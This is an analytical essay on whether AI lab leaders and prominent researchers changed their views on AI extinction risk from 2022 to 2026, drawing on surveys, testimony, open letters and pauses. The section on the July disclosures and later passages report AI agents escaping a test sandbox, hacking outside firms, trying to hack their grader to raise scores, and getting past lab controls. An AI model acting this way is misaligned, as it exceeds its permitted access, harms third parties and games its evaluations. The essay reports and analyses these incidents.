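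Practised forecasters gave lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

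The median expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives only the figure near 3 per cent, as if it represented all participants. Excluding a few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent. The tournament counted only near-total loss of life as extinction, while AI Impacts' question included permanent disempowerment, which partly explains why the tournament's figures are lower.

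Because the tournament ended before ChatGPT, it can't show whether 2023 changed anyone's estimate. It is more useful as a test of whether shared evidence produces agreement. Participants spent months with the same material and one another's arguments, yet the two groups' final estimates still differed about eightfold. New information makes people agree only if they already think similarly about how the danger works. If GPT-4 did push Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the same direction, they must have shared most of the argument beforehand.

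### What Hinton and Bengio say changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio both say that they changed their minds, and explain why. Hinton's reasons began with models he could use inside Google. In 2022 the company's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a milestone. In interviews after his resignation, he also compared GPT-4 with the human brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 seemed to hold hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Hinton concluded that these models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

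He also argues that a group of identical digital models can accumulate knowledge much faster than a group of people. Thousands of copies can learn from different data and then share everything they learn by exchanging the numbers that determine their behaviour. People have to explain what they learn to one another, and the listener may not understand.

Hinton had assumed that making models more like the brain would make them more capable, and that they had a long way to go. If they already learn better than brains do, human-level AI is closer, and he has a new reason to think that people would struggle to stay in charge of it. In terms of the formula, he revised both F and q, though it is unclear by how much because he has never claimed much precision. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody within a decade was not unreasonable, and added that "nobody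 knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Hinton's argument has obvious gaps. Brain connections and model parameters are different kinds of things, and GPT-4 was trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, which may explain its wide knowledge even if it doesn't learn better than a brain does. Wide knowledge also doesn't amount to the ability to take over the world. But the argument is specific, and he made it when the models were new.

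Bengio's change of view, which he attributed to ChatGPT, was mostly about how soon advanced AI would arrive. His reason for expecting danger, that a system may exploit loopholes in its instructions, doesn't depend on ChatGPT. Russell had published a version of this argument in 2014. AI Impacts quoted Russell's version in a 2022 survey, and 58 per cent of respondents called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field.

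He put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 per cent, starting from a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade. That implies a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives (0.2 / 0.5). If he had thought the chance of human-level AI within the decade was only 10 per cent, the same reasoning would have given a risk of 4 per cent (0.1 × 0.4). His stated risk could therefore have risen fivefold just because he expected human-level AI sooner, without any change in how dangerous he thought it would be.

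Hinton and Bengio both described their change of mind after they had gone public, when a clear account of conversion made them more persuasive. In Bengio's telling, the change has grown slightly larger over time. He told senators that he had expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but in a later TED talk, quoted by International Business Times, he gave the old expectation as "decades or centuries". He said "we" in the talk and probably meant the field as a whole. Hinton's belief changed some months before his public position did.

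### What the three chief executives say changed

Unlike Hinton, none of the three chief executives seems to have described himself in 2023 as a former sceptic whom a model had convinced.

Altman could hardly have first come to see AI as a grave threat in 2023, because he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015. People still quote that line as if it were recent. Scher and colleagues cite it without a date, directly after statements from 2023, as evidence of what company leaders think. Altman did come to expect the danger sooner, moving from decades away in 2015 to perhaps ten years away in May 2023. He also talked more about misuse, but he did not describe the danger as greater than he had in 2015.

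Amodei is the only one of the three who described new evidence of danger from his own company's work, and that evidence concerned biological weapons. His company's main technical reason for expecting very powerful AI was already several years old. The most likely changes in 2023 are therefore that he spoke more openly and began to worry about biological weapons. But he had published so little about extinction risk before then that he may have become more afraid of it earlier, for example in 2021, without anyone outside his circle knowing.

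Hassabis later said that language models had gone further than he might have thought possible. Like Bengio, he admitted underestimating the technology, but he did not say, as Bengio did, that this had made him afraid. Hassabis had also given his warning to TIME before ChatGPT came out, and he presented his concern as long-standing.

These accounts are fairly similar to the survey results. Researchers who answered anonymously and the two chief executives who commented on the pace of progress all said it was faster than they had expected, but hardly any of them reported a higher chance of disaster once powerful AI exists. Hinton, who didn't run a lab, is the clearest exception.

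The lab leaders may nevertheless have changed their minds when no survey was running. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, the month OpenAI finished training GPT-4. OpenAI staff could therefore compare the new model with the old ones that autumn, more than half a year before the researchers AI Impacts surveyed could. Google had PaLM, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude. If Altman became more frightened in those months, he did not show it in January 2023, when he predicted that GPT-4 would disappoint people.

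Private messages from autumn 2022 would be better evidence of whether Altman, Hassabis and Amodei changed their beliefs than anything they have said since. Musk's lawsuit made public many of Altman's emails from 2015 to 2017, which show how he talked about AI while recruiting a donor. No comparable collection from Hassabis or Amodei for late 2022 seems to be public.

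## What the same leaders said and did from 2024 to 2026

In early 2025 governments lost much of their interest in AI safety, while the models kept improving. Lab leaders should then have warned more loudly if evidence had prompted their 2023 warnings, or gone quiet if they had spoken because warning had become respectable. Altman changed his message to the Senate a great deal, while Amodei changed his very little. By September 2026 both wanted to slow AI development, although neither had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

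OpenAI began to retreat before the politics changed. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike, who led its team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in the same week. The company then dissolved the team, to which it had promised 20 per cent of its computing power less than a year earlier. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI said other teams would continue the research. Governments were still holding summits on AI safety that month, so commercial pressure explains the retreat better than the political mood does.

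### The Paris summit

The successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park took place in Paris in February 2025 and was called the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the audience he hadn't come to talk about safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). European leaders were moving the same way, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration because it considered the text too vague, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

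Amodei published a statement on Anthropic's website the same day, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He cited a report on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, written by nearly 100 experts, and Anthropic's finding that models can deceive their users. He wanted governments to make labs disclose how they were following their safety plans.

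He did adapt a little to the new political climate. He argued first that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian countries, which Vance could have agreed with, and raised the security risks second. He didn't mention extinction, but he had also avoided the word in his 2023 Senate testimony. Anthropic had little to gain from contradicting a new administration in its first month, so the statement is fairly good evidence that he meant it.

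### Altman's second Senate hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." In 2023 he had asked senators to create an agency to license the most capable models, which is a form of prior approval. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was now in power.

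Altman was the least keen of the four witnesses on a much smaller measure, according to Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell asked each of them whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, needed to set standards for AI. The heads of two hardware and cloud companies and the president of Microsoft said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

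The reversal was less complete than it sounds. Requiring a licence only for models close to AGI is narrower than the European rules Cruz had in mind, and OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules in Brussels as early as 2022. When Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He added that learning more about how the world works had made him more afraid of policy going too far. By that account, he had changed his mind about governments but still thought AI was as dangerous as before.

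His written evidence makes it hard to believe that he had become less worried because the danger had receded. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he told the committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He does not mention extinction or licences. He spends three sentences on safety, covering new risks and the company's testing, and then predicts that the good will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

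An earlier date for AGI should by itself have raised the near-term risk. Suppose Altman had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2029 from 25 to 80 per cent. For the risk by 2029 to stay the same, the chance of disaster if AGI arrived would have to fall by more than two-thirds, and he gave the senators no reason to think it had.

A shift in Altman's audience explains more. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Altman had also been milder with senators than with investors in 2023, so this was partly an old habit. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he again listed loss of control among the possibilities that frightened him, though he evidently no longer supported his earlier remedy. Even in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI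 testing*, he wanted Congress to pay for government tests of AI models but not to require approval before release.

### Probabilities in 2025

In September 2025 Amodei told an audience in Washington that he hated the term p(doom), and then gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios reports that he put the remaining 75 per cent on things going "really, really well". Those figures leave no chance of anything in between, so he probably didn't mean them to be precise.

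The figure was at the top of the 10 to 25 per cent range he had given in October 2023. His stated probability had therefore changed very little in two years, even though models had become much better. Researchers' estimates in the AI Impacts surveys also changed little between 2022 and 2023.

Hassabis still would not put a number on the risk. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said a figure would imply more precision than anybody had, but he called the risk more than zero and probably not negligible. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and is Hassabis's boss, had told Fridman earlier that year that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Musk, who by then ran his own lab, had put it as high as 20 per cent.

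The lab leaders did not have to make these remarks, which were unlikely to please politicians in 2025. Nor did they back away from their warnings together, as they should have if they had only been repeating one another. But most of the remarks were answers to interviewers' questions, and answering a question on a podcast takes much less commitment than signing a demand.

### The call for a prohibition

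In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon were also among the signers (Nolan, 2025). Hinton and Bengio signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

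Their stated probabilities don't explain the difference. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 per cent in 2023, and Amodei's figure was 25 per cent. In the condition for signing a pause letter, p × r × V > c, the three had a similar p, but Amodei had a far larger c because the statement would have outlawed, for an unknown number of years, what his company existed to build. He may also have had a lower r, if he thought a ban in democracies would let China take the lead.

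So the three men's absence is weak evidence of how much they feared extinction. It does show how much support for the 2023 statement depended on its making no demands. Hinton and Bengio signed both texts, but the lab leaders signed only the 2023 one, which placed no limits on their companies.

### The warnings return

Amodei returned to the subject at length in January 2026, in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often expressed in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that opinion had then swung too far towards opportunity. He wrote that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

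His company's conduct was less consistent. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to stop if its safeguards weren't ready (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). It did this as the models the pledge was meant for came closer. Amodei could reply that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful, but that was also true when he made the pledge.

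In June Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Altman and Hassabis published long statements within five weeks. On 16 July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the three agreed on the problem and were remarkably close on the solution. It called this the first time they had converged in writing, but all three had already signed the same short texts in 2023.

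The incident that people usually credit with changing the leaders' minds was not yet public in mid-July, so something else had brought them together by then. The US government had intervened twice in those five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so the three men may have been trying to influence rules that were coming anyway. All three had also seen AI begin to speed up AI research inside their own companies.

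| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Published similar proposals for regulation | Little |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems | Embarrassment, possible legal claims |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 lab employees | Asked for the tools to slow AI development | Little |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Disclosed incidents of its own | Embarrassment |
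| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training | Lost time |
| 12 September | Amodei, then Altman and Musk | Called for slower progress | Access for outside evaluators |
| 15 September | Mark Zuckerberg | Suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Little |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused more training and shelved a release | Lost time and sales |

### The July disclosures

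On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Soon afterwards he said on a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

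By July 2026 the labs could point to actual break-ins, and people outside the companies could check their account because the victims were other firms. Nothing comparable had happened in 2023, when the fears were about later systems. Bing's chatbot had insulted people, and GPT-4 had been ineffective when testers checked whether it could copy itself to other machines or raise money. Amodei's evidence on biological weapons had stayed mostly in private briefings.

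It is still unclear how relevant the break-ins are to the risk of extinction. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether such hacks happen because nobody can control the technology or because of ordinary negligence across the industry. If a company runs powerful hacking agents behind a weak barrier, better engineers might fix the problem. Someone who expects future agents to pursue their goals at people's expense will see the break-ins as an early and fairly exact example of that behavior.

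### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that once AI automates AI research, progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, though they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement doesn't mention the break-ins, and collecting that many signatures probably took longer than a week, so most of the work may have preceded the disclosure.

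The letter had 1,171 signatories at one count, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher number the next day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying that at some point AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

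In 2023 CAIS hoped its one sentence would create common knowledge of how many people were worried. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave almost the same reason for signing in 2026, saying he wanted common knowledge that the labs might need a way to coordinate. The fact people needed to share had changed from many of them being afraid to many being willing to slow down if the others did.

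Some of the old reluctance remained. On the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 people then on the list, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names, even though their companies' leaders had signed or approved and the press was covering the subject widely. Nearly half of the signatories came from Anthropic, where agreeing was presumably easiest. Both facts fit safety in numbers better than a simple response to evidence, since Google employees had seen much the same evidence.

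The clearest change from 2023 is that Meta staff signed. CAIS could point out then that no leader of the company had signed the extinction statement. Dawn Song signed that statement as a Berkeley professor and this one as a vice-president at Meta.

### What Amodei said had convinced him

The extinction debate reached a far larger public in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's main safety teams, backed him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that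 "most people could die" if people built superintelligence without better methods.

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was OpenAI's incident, in which the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

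He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need governments' help because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training.

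Amodei is more explicit here about changing his mind than any of the three chief executives was in 2023. He names the evidence and says roughly when he saw it. He changed his mind about the remedy, having already worried publicly for years about losing control of AI. His example of a ruined internet is a catastrophe well short of extinction.

He also said a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because its value depended on what the labs would do with the extra time. He argued that models then were too weak to deceive or scheme in any serious way, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

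In terms of the formula, he was saying that r, the share of the risk that a pause would remove, had been close to zero and no longer was. Later in 2023, Amodei put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause should sign if he expects the pause to remove more than 1 per cent of the risk at the lower probability, or 0.4 per cent at the higher one. Amodei's refusal makes sense only if he thought the six months would be almost worthless or would do his company great harm. His bacteria comparison is a reason to think the pause almost worthless, though he gave it three years afterwards.

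### Interest again

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on everyone's pace would protect Anthropic's lead, much as OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 might have protected OpenAI's.

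Axios reported that many people thought Hubinger's remark was a blunder, while others suspected that it too was "fear marketing", ahead of a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A blunder seems more likely, because a company about to sell shares doesn't usually want a senior employee to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

Karpf's point about the lead is stronger, but it doesn't fit the whole record. In March 2023 Anthropic was behind, and the pause letter would have held OpenAI at GPT-4 for six months while others caught up, but Amodei turned it down. If Anthropic really was ahead in 2026, Amodei's plan suited him much better than it suited Altman or Musk, who supported it anyway.

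### Why agreement was so quick

Altman and Musk both replied favourably on the Saturday the essay appeared, and *The American Conservative* published Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026) that afternoon. Hassabis expressed support soon after, according to Alberto, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Hendrycks had needed about a month of private approaches to get three of these men to sign the one-sentence warning in 2023.

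The speed looks like the effect of common information. They had all read about the same incident, and people with similar theories of how AI goes wrong should draw similar conclusions from it. But safety in numbers predicts the same thing. In Kuran's model, let S be the share of others a person expects to speak and x the strength of his private agreement. If the social reward of each side equals its share of people, and the satisfaction of honesty equals x or 1 − x, he speaks out when

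S + x > 1

A lab leader with an x of 0.7 who expects a fifth of his peers to call for slower progress has a total of 0.9, so he keeps quiet. If a frightening incident raises his x to 0.85, the total is 1.05 and he speaks. If the incident doesn't change his x, but Amodei's essay makes him expect two-fifths of his peers to speak, the total is 1.1 and he also speaks. He posts the same message on the same Saturday in both cases. An incident can also raise both his x and the share of peers he expects to speak, because each leader knows that the others have seen it and can guess that they are now more willing to speak.

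The dates help only a little in telling whether new evidence or other people's statements prompted each leader to speak. Altman talked of pacing within days of his own company's disclosure, more than six weeks before Amodei's essay, so he did not need Amodei to go first. This suggests he was responding to the evidence, or at least to an embarrassment. Amodei's essay came 53 days after the disclosure. In that time METR published a detailed investigation of the incident, which he cites, and Coxon's resignation made the subject hard to avoid. He could have been waiting for either. Alberto thought the essay would be well received partly because others had "paved the way", which comes close to describing a falling threshold.

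The leaders responded faster than in 2023 partly because they already knew one another's positions from the essays of June and July. A reply on social media also takes less time to write than a signature takes to clear with lawyers.

Agreeing is also easier than slowing down. A chief executive has more reason to endorse a plan when two rivals endorse it, but if they slow down, he may have more reason to speed up, because getting ahead is worth more and fewer companies are competing to do it. This is why Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, and why Amodei wanted outsiders inside each company to check that it was keeping its word.

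Zuckerberg did not join in. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that, three days after the essay, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety and security concerns. His own chief scientist had signed the July statement. The head of a large lab could therefore still dissent, as LeCun had in 2023, though Zuckerberg accepted much more of the premise than LeCun ever had.

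Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China. The leaders were asking for something the president did not want, so deference to whoever holds power does not easily explain their position. But senators were calling for action, employees were signing statements and resigning, and millions of people had just learned what the labs' own staff thought about extinction. A leader who wanted to follow opinion could therefore have chosen either side.

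### Acts that cost something

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, whereas the labs' most expensive commitments in 2023 had been promises about the future. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until the end of the month, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, after more incidents in which agents got past its controls, it paused further training of its most capable models (Associated Press, 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

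These pauses are much better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals kept working. But they show only that OpenAI's leaders took the misbehaviour of their current models seriously. Any company whose product had broken into other firms' computers would have to stop and repair it, if only for legal reasons. The further claim that AI could cause human extinction still depends on the argument Altman made in 2015.

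Some people inside the labs also joined the scientists who had warned in 2023. In late September Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Three years earlier Hinton had felt he had to leave Google to talk freely about the danger, but Pachocki and Clark kept their jobs when they wrote with him.
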